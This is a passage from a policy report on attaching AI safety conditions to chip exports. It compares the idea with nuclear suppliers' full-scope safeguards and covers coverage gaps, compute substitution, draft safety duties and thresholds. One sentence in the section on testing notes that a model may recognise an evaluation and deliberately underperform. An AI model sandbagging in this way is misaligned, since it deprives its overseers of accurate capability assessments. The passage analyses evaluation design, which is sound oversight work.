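| Newly licensed | 60,000 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Bought earlier | 15,000 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
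| From another supplier | 10,000 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Rented abroad | 20,000 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| **Total covered** | | **60,000 (57%)** | **85,000 (81%)** | **105,000 (100%)** |

A data-centre condition would cover slightly more than the new chips if the operator kept some older ones in the same building. A company-wide condition would cover all 105,000 chips only if every firm using any of them had also bought new chips and accepted the terms.

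At the speed and efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, the 45,000 chips outside the item-specific condition could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine weeks. The 20,000 rented chips could do it in under five months, so even a country with 81 per cent coverage could produce a frontier model that nobody had checked. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that controls must cover every place with enough capacity to break an agreement. By that standard, how much training the uncovered chips could do matters more than their share of the total.

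A rule that follows developers abroad closes this gap but creates a conflict of laws, because a developer would answer to two regulators if the country hosting the rented chips has its own rules. Governments would also need the territorial rule, since foreign companies may rent some of the 85,000 chips at home. Tax authorities face a similar overlap when a company earns income abroad, and they rely on treaties to settle which country taxes what.

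An item-specific condition can cover a growing share of a buyer's computing power over time, because new chip purchases can outweigh older stock. According to *Data Insights*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the invented country bought the equivalent of another 150,000 H100s next year under the same condition, and nothing else changed, the condition would cover 82 per cent of its computing power instead of 57 per cent. But the 45,000 uncovered chips would remain, and better algorithms would let developers do more with them.

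### The substitution problem

A buyer can also use a monitored shipment to free its other chips. Before the sale, the 25,000 older and foreign-made chips in the invented country might be used to answer customers' questions and screen bank payments. When the 60,000 new chips arrive, the firms move this work onto them. Inspectors at the new site see harmless work, just as the buyer promised. The 25,000 other chips are then free for a training run that nobody monitors, and could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

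Nobody has broken the condition, yet the sale has increased the country's capacity for unmonitored training. Critics of nuclear sales to India similarly argued that imported fuel for inspected reactors would leave more domestic uranium for weapons.

A buyer would have plenty of ordinary work to move onto the chips covered by the condition. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. But companies normally want their newest chips for training and can serve customers on older ones, so a developer that did the opposite would train more slowly. Work that runs on Huawei chips also needs new software before it can run on Nvidia's. An inspector who found a country's best training chips running only chatbots would have good reason to ask what the older ones were used for, but under an item-specific condition the buyer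 would not have to answer.

Company-wide records of computing use would expose the swap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all the computing time they use, with details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the kind of chip. They designed this to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same logs would let an exporter see that the buyer had moved customer service to one site and training to another.

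Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method robust enough against a company that wants to cheat. They think extra auditing could cut the error to about 6 per cent. If that meant 6 per cent of the invented country's chips, it would be 6,300 chips. In three months, those could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

Two companies could also make this swap with each other. The first would buy the new chips, accept the condition and take over the second's customers. The second would then use its old chips for training. Only a country-wide condition deals with this, and only if the regulator knows about the second company's chips.

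### What a full-scope safety condition might say

The closest thing to a common standard is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to the most advanced models. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the chapter with California's law on frontier AI and other sources to show what a developer's own policy could look like, so an exporter would have existing text to work from.

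Signatories to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers have not signed. A chip condition based on the code would require little new from the signatories but much more from a developer that sells nothing in Europe.

Drawing on the code where it has usable numbers, an exporter might ask the buyer's government to write five duties into law:

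1. **Notice.** A developer reports any planned training run of more than 10²⁵ operations at least 30 days before it starts.
2. **Tests.** The developer tests the model for an agreed list of dangerous capabilities before anyone outside the development team uses it.
3. **Security.** The developer encrypts the model's weights and keeps a register of every device that stores them.
4. **Evaluators.** Independent experts get at least 20 working days with the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible.
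5. **Incidents.** The developer reports its model's part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, in a serious cyber breach or theft of weights within five, in a death within ten, and in other serious harm within 15.

Notice is fairly easy to define because it depends on a number. The AI Act already requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. An exporter would still have to say which operations count. Otherwise, a developer could start from a downloaded model and report only the operations it added. Belfield treats notice as a first step, after which regulators might require a risk assessment before a large training run and eventually their permission, as they do for some high-risk biological experiments and for rocket launches.

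Tests are much harder to specify. Under the code, developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, a developer sets its own risk levels based on what a model can do. The levels must be measurable, but they can differ between developers, so the same model might pass at one company and fail at another. The code also calls for at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These would help an inspector confirm that the developer ran the test, but not that it was hard enough.

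Test results also depend on the budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many tokens an AI agent needs to finish a task, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that longer tasks need more. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes a model look less capable than it is. If a condition only required developers to test for hacking ability, a developer could comply but stop before the model had time to succeed. To be verifiable, the condition would have to name the tasks, the tools and the minimum budget. Even then, a model may recognise a test and underperform, which the code tells developers to guard against.

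Security is the easiest of the five to inspect because the code lists concrete measures, such as at least 256-bit encryption and a review of who can access the weights at least every six months. At minimum, the code requires protection against insiders and against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. An exporter may want protection against stronger attackers, such as a hostile state, which could spend far more. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The third level should stop criminal syndicates.

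The security duties also end when a developer publishes the weights, and they never apply to a model less capable than one already public. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the lag is similar for other capabilities, the duty to protect a frontier model would last little more than half a year. An exporter worried about publication would need a separate rule on it.

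The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for evaluators to run most tests, and it defines independence as having no financial, operational or management ties to the developer. An inspector could check both. The requirement for "adequate" access to the model is vaguer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests a clearer test. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and let them see roughly what its own risk assessors see. The code also lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, which could become the normal outcome in a country with few experts. An exporter could avoid this by agreeing a list of evaluators in advance.

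The deadlines for reporting incidents are precise, but they start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that doesn't look into incidents may therefore never have to file a report, and a supplier could prove that a report was late far more easily than that one was missing.

An exporter could not copy the code's timing either. The code's main deadline for a full risk assessment is the day before a model goes on sale in the EU. A developer that builds a model for its own government may never sell it anywhere, so the draft above ties the deadline to the model's first use outside the development team.

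An exporter could therefore verify most of the procedure, including whether the developer gave notice, protected the weights, admitted evaluators and met its deadlines. There is no agreed way yet to verify that the resulting model was safe.

### What breadth costs

A full-scope condition sends inspectors to places that hold nothing from the supplier, including laboratories full of another country's chips. Companies have resisted such access before. In the 1990s, according to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing its trade secrets. Belfield would limit AI inspections to the largest clusters and let inspectors check randomly selected chips or racks for tampering. These inspections would protect secrets but would not show whether a developer had tested its models, so the five duties above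 need more intrusive checks.

Developers also haven't agreed what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in ability. Direct tests have problems too, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

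Limits on particular kinds of work are hard to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a rule that experts would apply consistently and that companies could not evade by relabelling their projects. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both aims, but would also restrict safety research and customer service. They therefore propose a narrower definition and accept that it will sometimes catch harmless work. A buyer country might see less reason to accept such errors when a foreign supplier decides the doubtful cases.

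Checking compliance also requires staff. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text of the EU's safety chapter, the experts who led the drafting backed a plan to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and its whole AI Act team to 200. They wanted these staff to be paid much more than governments usually offer, because the EU competes with AI companies for the same people. Smaller countries would find hiring even harder and might have to use the shared monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose.

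The broader the condition, the more buyers will refuse it. The invented country gives a rough idea of how many refusals would cancel out the wider coverage. Suppose that all buyers resemble it and would accept a condition on the new chips alone, which covers 60,000 chips in each country. A territorial condition covers 85,000, so it covers more chips overall than the narrower condition only if more than 71 per cent of buyers accept it. For a condition that also applies to the country's developers abroad, the figure is 57 per cent.

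This sum leaves out what happens to the countries that refuse. Without the 60,000 chips, they have less computing power for dangerous work unless another supplier fills the gap. The more of these lost sales an exporter expects Huawei to replace, the more it should worry about refusals.

### Conditions that grow with the amount of compute

An exporter could reduce these costs by asking more of buyers who have more chips. The tiers below are illustrative and count H100s or their equivalent:

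| Chips | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 for one owner | Location and customer checks on the exported chips |
| 1,000 to 10,000 for one owner | Also records of computing use for the whole data centre |
| 10,000 to 100,000 for one owner | Also the five safety duties, for the whole company |
| More than 100,000 in one country | The five duties by law, for every frontier developer in the country |

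It makes sense to start the safety duties at 10,000 H100s, because that many can perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month, while 1,000 would need nearly ten months. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 is also about the smallest cluster that satellites can find reliably. With this threshold, small buyers, who could most easily switch to Huawei, would face few demands.

The exporter would have to decide what to count. The invented country would fall below the top tier if only the 85,000 chips it has at home counted, but would reach it if the 20,000 its firms rent abroad counted too. An owner with 12,000 chips could split them between two subsidiaries to avoid the safety duties, so the exporter should count together all chips under the same ultimate parent.

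Researchers have not agreed on where to set the thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four plans for international agreements that limit training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ operations. Two other plans would require licences from that level and ban runs above 10²⁷. The strictest would ban runs from 10²⁴ and start monitoring at 10²². The limits differ partly because the plans have different aims, since a government that wants to halt progress needs a lower limit than one that wants to supervise it.

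Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, and it can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. The experts behind the EU chapter assumed that its duties would fall on 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. As algorithms improve, some dangerous models may also stay below the threshold. Moving the threshold in either direction makes one of these problems worse.

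Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a developer matched an earlier model's performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. They would not use the tests themselves as the trigger, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. The revisions would have to be frequent. The EU experts suggest reviewing the code about every two years, but in that time the compute needed for a given capability would fall about ninefold at the slower rate estimated earlier and 36-fold at the faster one.

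Even at the slower rate, a safety threshold of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 1,100 after two years to cover the same models. A site of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, which makes it hard to spot from above. An exporter could still write the lower number into its condition, but it would increasingly depend on buyers to declare their own data centres.

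## Whether nuclear supply conditions brought holdout states into safeguards

A broad condition of supply is worth imposing only if enough buyers accept it, and the nuclear exporters' full-scope rule is the best available evidence on whether they do. At the start of 1990, nine states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had significant nuclear activity but had not accepted safeguards on all of it: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Algeria, Cuba, India, Pakistan and Israel. By 2004, six of them had accepted such safeguards, but it is hard to say how many did so because of the exporters.

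### How one supplier's condition became a common rule

India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied without international safeguards. Stewart's *Finally a functional regime* (2025), a history based largely on British archives, attributes the lack of safeguards partly to timing, since the two governments agreed the sale before the IAEA existed. Canada then tightened its terms after the explosion, announcing in December 1976 that it would sign new nuclear contracts only with non-nuclear-weapon states that had joined the NPT or otherwise accepted safeguards on their whole programme.

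The United States followed with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, which also applied to existing customers. They had about two years to accept full-scope safeguards or lose their supply, unless the president granted a waiver.

Most other suppliers did not require full-scope safeguards, largely because of France. Before a Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) meeting in September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven members wanted a full-scope condition and that two more would agree if France did. But France had not joined the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and refused to tie its exports to the treaty. Britain sought a compromise that its officials called "contamination". Any plant that handled inspected material would also be inspected, so safeguards would spread through a buyer's programme without a formal demand that they cover everything. The suppliers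 did not agree to this either.

The full group did not meet again for more than 13 years after September 1977. The Carter administration had turned its attention to plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, and had started an international study of the fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of the policy, later told Stewart that the study was a way to put off the question of full-scope safeguards.

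The next big change came in 1990, when West Germany announced a full-scope condition at the NPT's review conference. According to Nonpro Archive's *Page 37 from FCO 177-779* (2023), a West German diplomat had told Britain to expect little practical effect, because West Germany already applied strict safeguards and would make exceptions for existing contracts. Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland then adopted the condition too, according to a British file summarised in Nonpro Archive's *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023). France was also preparing to join the NPT, which it did in August 1992.

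Most of the 27 governments that adopted the common rule in Warsaw on 3 April 1992 already had some version of it. British officials noted afterwards that the national terms had varied and that "implementation has been patchy". The Warsaw rule, which came more than 15 years after Canada's announcement, therefore closed gaps between suppliers more than it introduced a new demand.

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War gave governments the political will to finally make comprehensive safeguards a condition of nuclear supply. Yet Iraq already met that condition, since it had joined the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

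### What happened to the nine

| State | Comprehensive safeguards in force | What probably mattered most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | September 1991 | Fewer outside threats, the end of apartheid and a wish to end its isolation |
| Argentina | March 1994 (signed December 1991) | Reconciliation with Brazil, civilian rule, economic reform and access to technology |
| Brazil | March 1994 (signed December 1991) | The same changes, in step with Argentina |
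| Chile | 1995 | Its neighbours' decision and Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone |
| Algeria | 1997 | Diplomatic pressure after the exposure of a Chinese-built reactor in 1991 |
| Cuba | 2004 | The end of its Soviet-backed reactor project, and support for regional disarmament |
| India | Never; chosen civilian sites only | Rivalry with China and Pakistan, and its own weapons programme |
| Pakistan | Never; imported and other selected sites only | Rivalry with India, and supplies from China |
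| Israel | Never; one small research reactor only | Reliance on an undeclared arsenal |

South Africa, Argentina and Brazil committed to safeguards in 1991, before the NSG adopted its rule at the Warsaw meeting. The rule can't have caused those decisions unless the three governments expected it. Individual suppliers' conditions could have influenced them, since Canada and the United States had set theirs more than a decade earlier and West Germany had just announced its own.

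South Africa is weak evidence that denying nuclear supply brings holdout states into safeguards. The United States stopped supplying it with reactor fuel in the 1970s, and South Africa went on to build six nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in 1990, after Cuban troops had begun to leave Angola and as the government prepared to end apartheid. The prospect of normal trade made joining the NPT more attractive, but nuclear supply was a small part of what South Africa stood to regain.

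Only Chile, Algeria and Cuba accepted full safeguards under agreements made after the 1992 rule, and it is hard to see how the rule influenced those decisions. Chile had a small nuclear programme and acted alongside its larger neighbours. Algeria had bought its most worrying reactor from China, which did not join the NSG until 2004. Cuba stopped building its two Soviet-designed power reactors in 1992 because it could no longer pay for them.

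Ukraine, which is not on the list, offers better evidence of supplier influence. At Warsaw the suppliers also appealed to the new states of the former Soviet Union to join the NPT and accept full-scope safeguards, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992). Ukraine had Soviet warheads on its territory and power reactors that ran on Russian fuel. In January 1994 it agreed to give up the warheads in return for reactor fuel, security assurances and American aid, and it joined the treaty that December. It needed the fuel and had no ready substitute, but it was also bargaining over its security.

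### Argentina and Brazil

In the mid-1970s Argentina and Brazil were rivals that suspected each other of wanting a bomb, and both were soon under military rule. Both rejected the NPT as unfair. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and asked for safeguards only on what it supplied and what Brazil derived from it.

Supply conditions at first drove Argentina and Brazil further from inspection. After the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors, Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which it revealed in 1983. Brazil's armed forces started a parallel programme outside the safeguarded German deal, and in 1987 the government announced that it too could enrich uranium. A government that fears a cut-off has a reason to make the product itself, and conditions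 attached to specific supplied items do not cover a plant it builds at home.

Argentina and Brazil could also turn to other suppliers. In 1979 Argentina chose a West German reactor and a Swiss heavy-water plant over a cheaper Canadian offer, largely because Canada insisted on full-scope safeguards. When American law blocked fuel for Brazil's first power reactor, Brazil turned to the European enrichment company URENCO. When France and Canada competed to sell reactors to China in the 1980s, France was not bound to insist on safeguards, which probably helped the French company Framatome win the first contract, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Safeguards*.

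The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil, meanwhile, began to ease before either country returned to democracy. Their military governments settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year. Civilian presidents took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. They issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy in November 1985 and visited each other's once-secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, but neither government would accept full international safeguards. Democracy made the programmes more open, but it can't by itself explain why the two countries agreed to those safeguards in 1990 and 1991.

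Economic reform fits those dates better. Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in July 1989, and Fernando Collor became president of Brazil in March 1990. Both wanted to open inefficient economies to trade and to improve relations with Washington, foreign lenders and suppliers of advanced technology. In September 1990 Collor publicly closed a shaft that the Brazilian military had dug for nuclear tests. Two months later the two presidents announced that they would negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

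West Germany's new condition came between Collor's inauguration and that announcement. It mattered to both countries because each had a German-designed power reactor under construction, Atucha 2 in Argentina and Angra 2 in Brazil. The exception for existing contracts reduced the immediate threat, but neither government could expect to buy more from West Germany on the old terms. With the United States, Canada and now West Germany setting the same condition, they had few good suppliers left.

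If Argentina and Brazil had only wanted to reassure each other, their joint inspection agency, ABACC, would have been enough. But they also admitted IAEA inspectors, whose main value was to convince outsiders, including suppliers and lenders. Argentina stayed out of the NPT itself until 1995 and Brazil until 1998, because suppliers' conditions did not require membership and both still disliked the treaty.

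The most plausible explanation is that the governments accepted inspection because reconciliation had made it safe and economic reform had made isolation more damaging. Isolation would have meant losing nuclear supply, among other things. American pressure had earlier led military governments with other suppliers to build two enrichment plants. The same pressure contributed to full safeguards once new governments wanted closer ties with the West and the other suppliers were disappearing.

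### What statistical and archival studies have found

Case histories can mislead if they all cover the same few difficult countries. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) combines a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to stop programmes already under way.

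Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, supports the first half of that finding. Sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases (about 14 per cent) once a programme had begun, according to a reviewer in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The fall in new programmes fits the second half. Nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so between 1980 and Miller's doctoral work, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

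Miller explains both results by selection. A leader who expects sanctions, and whose country depends heavily on the United States, will probably not start a weapons programme. Those who start anyway either have little to lose or want the bomb very strongly, so sanctions rarely change their minds. Suppose 20 governments consider a programme, and the threat of sanctions persuades 12 to drop the idea. Washington sanctions the eight that go ahead, and one gives in. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of one in eight, although the policy changed 13 of the 20 decisions.

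Imposed sanctions can still work when a government has misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan had started their nuclear weapons programmes before Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the 1970s, and both backed down. Iraq, and for a time Iran, faced broader international sanctions than they had probably expected.

A list of states that refused full safeguards understates the effect of supply conditions, because it leaves out every state that accepted safeguards early to keep its suppliers. South Korea, for example, ratified the NPT in April 1975 while it was trying to buy a Canadian reactor. Canada had made ratification a condition of the sale, so South Korea never became one of the nine holdouts. Nobody knows how much the list understates the effect, because most governments that joined the NPT had other reasons to do so.

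Miller's results do not measure the effect of the full-scope condition directly. The American policy put military and economic support at risk as well as nuclear trade, and Miller's measure of dependence includes trade, aid and the presence of American troops. The outcome is whether a state pursued a bomb, not whether it accepted inspectors. The reviewers also point out that the NSG appeared at about the same time as the sanctions laws, which makes their effects hard to separate. Miller did account for NPT membership and found a similar pattern with and without it.

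Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, studies supply itself. Using documents from 20 archives, sources in eight languages and dozens of interviews, Gheorghe identified who had provided 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enrichment or reprocessing. The study compares the resulting record of nuclear trade, which runs to 2014, with the number of countries that acquired nuclear weapons:

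| Period | Nuclear market | New nuclear-armed states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945–1974 | Suppliers competed freely | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | The superpowers cooperated to restrict sales | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | The United States dominated and tightened the rules | 1, while South Africa disarmed |

In the 1950s India exploited competition among nuclear suppliers. Its officials told Washington about Soviet offers, and told Western suppliers just enough about their rivals to draw better bids. India obtained a reactor from Canada with American help, another reactor design from Britain, and reprocessing technology from the United States, and it refused international safeguards on the imports. Gheorghe argues that a cartel of suppliers prevents this kind of bargaining by offering every buyer the same terms. The great powers can organise a cartel most easily when one of them dominates, or when two have fairly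 good relations.

The pattern is striking, but the sample is only ten countries, and much else changed between the periods. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, suggests two other explanations. The NPT and related agreements grew stronger over time, regardless of the balance of power, and suppliers learned from India's test which technologies were too dangerous to sell. Either could have slowed the spread of weapons without a well-run cartel.

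Stewart doubts that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was well run, whereas Gheorghe treats it as highly effective from 1975. The full group did not meet between 1977 and 1991, and during that time Pakistan built an enrichment programme largely from parts that were not on the trigger list. Britain learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which regulate the electricity supply to centrifuges but also have ordinary industrial uses. Pakistan had functioning centrifuges in 1978, the year Britain decided to control inverters. Britain then had to approach 11 other governments separately because the suppliers had no working forum for agreeing a common control.

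Part of the disagreement comes from what each author counts. Gheorghe's data cover sales of whole facilities, which became rarer and more tightly controlled, but leave out components, which Pakistan was buying. The restrictions on enrichment and reprocessing plants also began well before the full-scope rule. The fall in new nuclear states after 1975 is therefore evidence for refusing to sell the most dangerous equipment, but only weak evidence for asking buyers to open all their sites. The bookseller Woodslane's summary of Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, describes Brazil as a latecomer that ran into "a coordinated wall of supplier discipline", which fits Brazil in 1990 much better than in 1975.

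### The exceptions

The suppliers' 1992 rule had two exceptions. Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), a supplier could still sell to a holdout state if the transfer was "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and those facilities were under safeguards. The rule also did not apply to existing agreements and contracts, though the suppliers stressed that they wanted to bring all supplies into line with it.

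In 2001, Russia used the safety exception to send enriched uranium to India's Tarapur reactors, whose American fuel supply had ended two decades earlier. Critics said this undermined the rule. A reactor short of fuel can shut down, so fresh fuel serves mainly to keep it running rather than to keep it safe. If "safe operation" includes ordinary refuelling, a supplier can keep fuelling a reactor for its whole life even though the recipient has refused full safeguards.

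China relied on the exception for existing contracts. When it joined the NSG in 2004, it reportedly declared that two power reactors at Chashma in Pakistan came under an earlier agreement. In 2010 it announced two more, and Bowen reports that it made the same claim for them. China later built two larger reactors near Karachi, which started up in 2021 and 2022. The IAEA inspects these reactors, but Pakistan has never had to open its military sites to inspectors to get them. Other members could object, but the NSG cannot overrule how a government interprets its own contracts.

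The third exception was a deliberate change of policy. The United States wanted closer relations with India, and in September 2008 it persuaded the NSG to allow nuclear exports to safeguarded civilian sites there. A first meeting in August had failed because several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted stricter terms.

In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes and place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014, eight more than earlier supply agreements required. It also agreed to accept an Additional Protocol for its civilian programme, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. Finally, it promised to follow the NSG's export guidelines and support talks on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons.

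India did not join the NPT, give up its weapons or stop producing material for more. It chose which reactors to call civilian, and eight stayed outside inspection. The suppliers had in effect returned to an item-specific condition for India.

Supporters of the deal could say that three decades of denial had not persuaded India to accept full safeguards, while an offer of trade brought eight more reactors under inspection. Denial did make that offer more valuable, because Indian reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. But the waiver also showed other holdouts that a large and strategically useful country could wait for the rule to change. Pakistan has asked for equal treatment ever since. When India applied to join the NSG in 2016, China opposed its application and linked it to Pakistan's. Neither country had become a member by 2026.

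### Why the Additional Protocol never became a general condition

The 1992 rule did not fix the weakness that Iraq had exposed. Once the Additional Protocol became available in 1997, requiring it as well was the obvious next step. In 2000 the NSG encouraged states to adopt the protocol, and in 2005 it acknowledged that members were discussing whether to make it a condition of supply, but they never agreed to do so.

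Bowen traces the failure mainly to the group's membership. In 2021 Argentina and Brazil had not signed an Additional Protocol, and Belarus had signed one but not brought it into force. All three were members with nuclear power programmes, so a strict rule would have cut off their imports, and each could block it. China's sales to Pakistan would also have been at risk, and members of the Non-Aligned Movement objected on principle.

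The suppliers had faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when France refused a condition based on a treaty it had not joined. That deadlock ended when France changed its position on the treaty. Argentina and Brazil have had less reason to change their positions, because they already accept inspectors from both ABACC and the IAEA.

In 2011 the group did agree to require an Additional Protocol, but only for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Since 1978 the guidelines had told members to "exercise restraint" in selling it, without saying what that meant. This vague wording became harder to defend after the exposure of the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The new text included a temporary exception for regional arrangements, which protected Argentina and Brazil. Few other countries were trying to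 buy enrichment or reprocessing plants, so members gave up little by agreeing.

Bowen suggested ways to extend the rule to all trigger-list goods, such as an exception for existing contracts or a grace period until 2025 or 2027. Such an exception would invite the same arguments as those over China's reactors in Pakistan. The NSG had not adopted a grace period when the 2025 date passed, and according to its 2026 account of its rules, trigger-list sales still depend on full-scope safeguards.

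States have kept adopting the Additional Protocol anyway. The number of United Nations members without one in force fell from 57 in June 2021 to about 50 by mid-2025. Individual suppliers can also demand more than the NSG does. The United States required an Additional Protocol in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which had no nuclear industry yet and wanted to show that its intentions were peaceful.

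### What this record can show about chips

The nuclear suppliers' condition put real pressure on only a few countries. More than 140 states had joined the NPT by 1992, and the non-nuclear-weapon states among them had already promised under the treaty to accept the full safeguards the NSG required. An AI safety condition would be a new demand on almost every buyer, so the small number of nuclear holdouts does not indicate how many chip buyers would refuse.

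The record is more useful for understanding when pressure works. Miller found that this depended on how much a state relied on the United States overall. A Gulf monarchy that relies on American troops might therefore accept conditions on chips even if Huawei offered it a substitute. Without a Huawei alternative, a large country with its own industry and few ties to Washington might still refuse them. Argentina was less dependent on the United States, and it chose a German reactor that came with weaker conditions.

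Buyers also need to believe that complying will leave them better off. Coe, a reviewer in the symposium by Saunders and colleagues, argues that inducements should work under the same conditions as sanctions, provided they are generous enough and the buyer expects to lose them if it misbehaves. France and Pakistan ignored American offers because they expected the benefits either way. The opposite problem arises when a buyer expects to be punished whatever it does. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a state has changed its nuclear policy, rather than withholding it over unrelated disputes. For chips, that would mean approving sales promptly when a buyer met the safety terms, even if Washington still disliked its trade policy.

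American control over AI chips resembles the suppliers' position in 1992 more than Canada's in 1976, because the United States can restrict most of the best chips without waiting for other suppliers to agree. But the politics are less favourable. In the 1970s even the Soviet Union favoured the full-scope condition, while France, an American ally, blocked it. Gheorghe predicts that suppliers will cooperate less as rivalry among several great powers grows. China and the United States would turn away the same customers only if they saw unsafe AI in other countries as a shared danger, and neither has yet made AI safety a common condition of sale.

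The 15 years between Canada's announcement and the Warsaw rule would also be far too long for AI chips, which change every year or two. An exporter might do better to set its own condition first, as Canada did, and accept losing some sales until others copy it.

Nobody could yet test an AI safety condition the way Miller and Gheorghe tested nuclear policy. They could count bombs, reactors and weapons programmes, and still struggled to separate one cause from another. To judge a condition on chip access, researchers would need an agreed way to recognise dangerous AI projects, including those that developers planned but dropped because they expected to lose their chips.

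## What rights a supplier keeps after delivery

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule governs who may buy. To keep some control over goods after export, the United States relies on agreements with individual customers, known as 123 agreements after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It has more than 20, and each sets the terms for trade in reactors, major reactor parts and fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that an agreement does not guarantee any trade. Every export still needs its own licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

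Section 123, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, sets nine requirements for an agreement. The president can waive any of them for a particular country, but Congress must then pass a law approving the agreement. Without a waiver, an agreement takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a law to stop it.

### The main clauses

| Right | What triggers it | Who decides |
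| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting safeguards | Delivery | Nobody; the duty is automatic |
| Retransfer consent | The buyer wants to pass supplied goods to another country or an unauthorised person | The US Energy Department, after consulting other agencies |
| Consent to enrichment and reprocessing | The buyer wants to enrich supplied uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel | The same |
| Fallback safeguards | IAEA inspections stop | Both governments, usually with the IAEA |
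| Right of return | The buyer explodes a nuclear device, or ends or repudiates its IAEA safeguards agreement | The US government |

Safeguards on supplied goods last "so long as the material or equipment remains under the jurisdiction or control" of the buyer, even if the agreement ends. They also cover plutonium that the buyer makes with those goods. The buyer must also accept full-scope safeguards, but only as a condition of continued American supply. A buyer that no longer wants American goods can escape that condition, though it must still accept inspections of everything it has already received.

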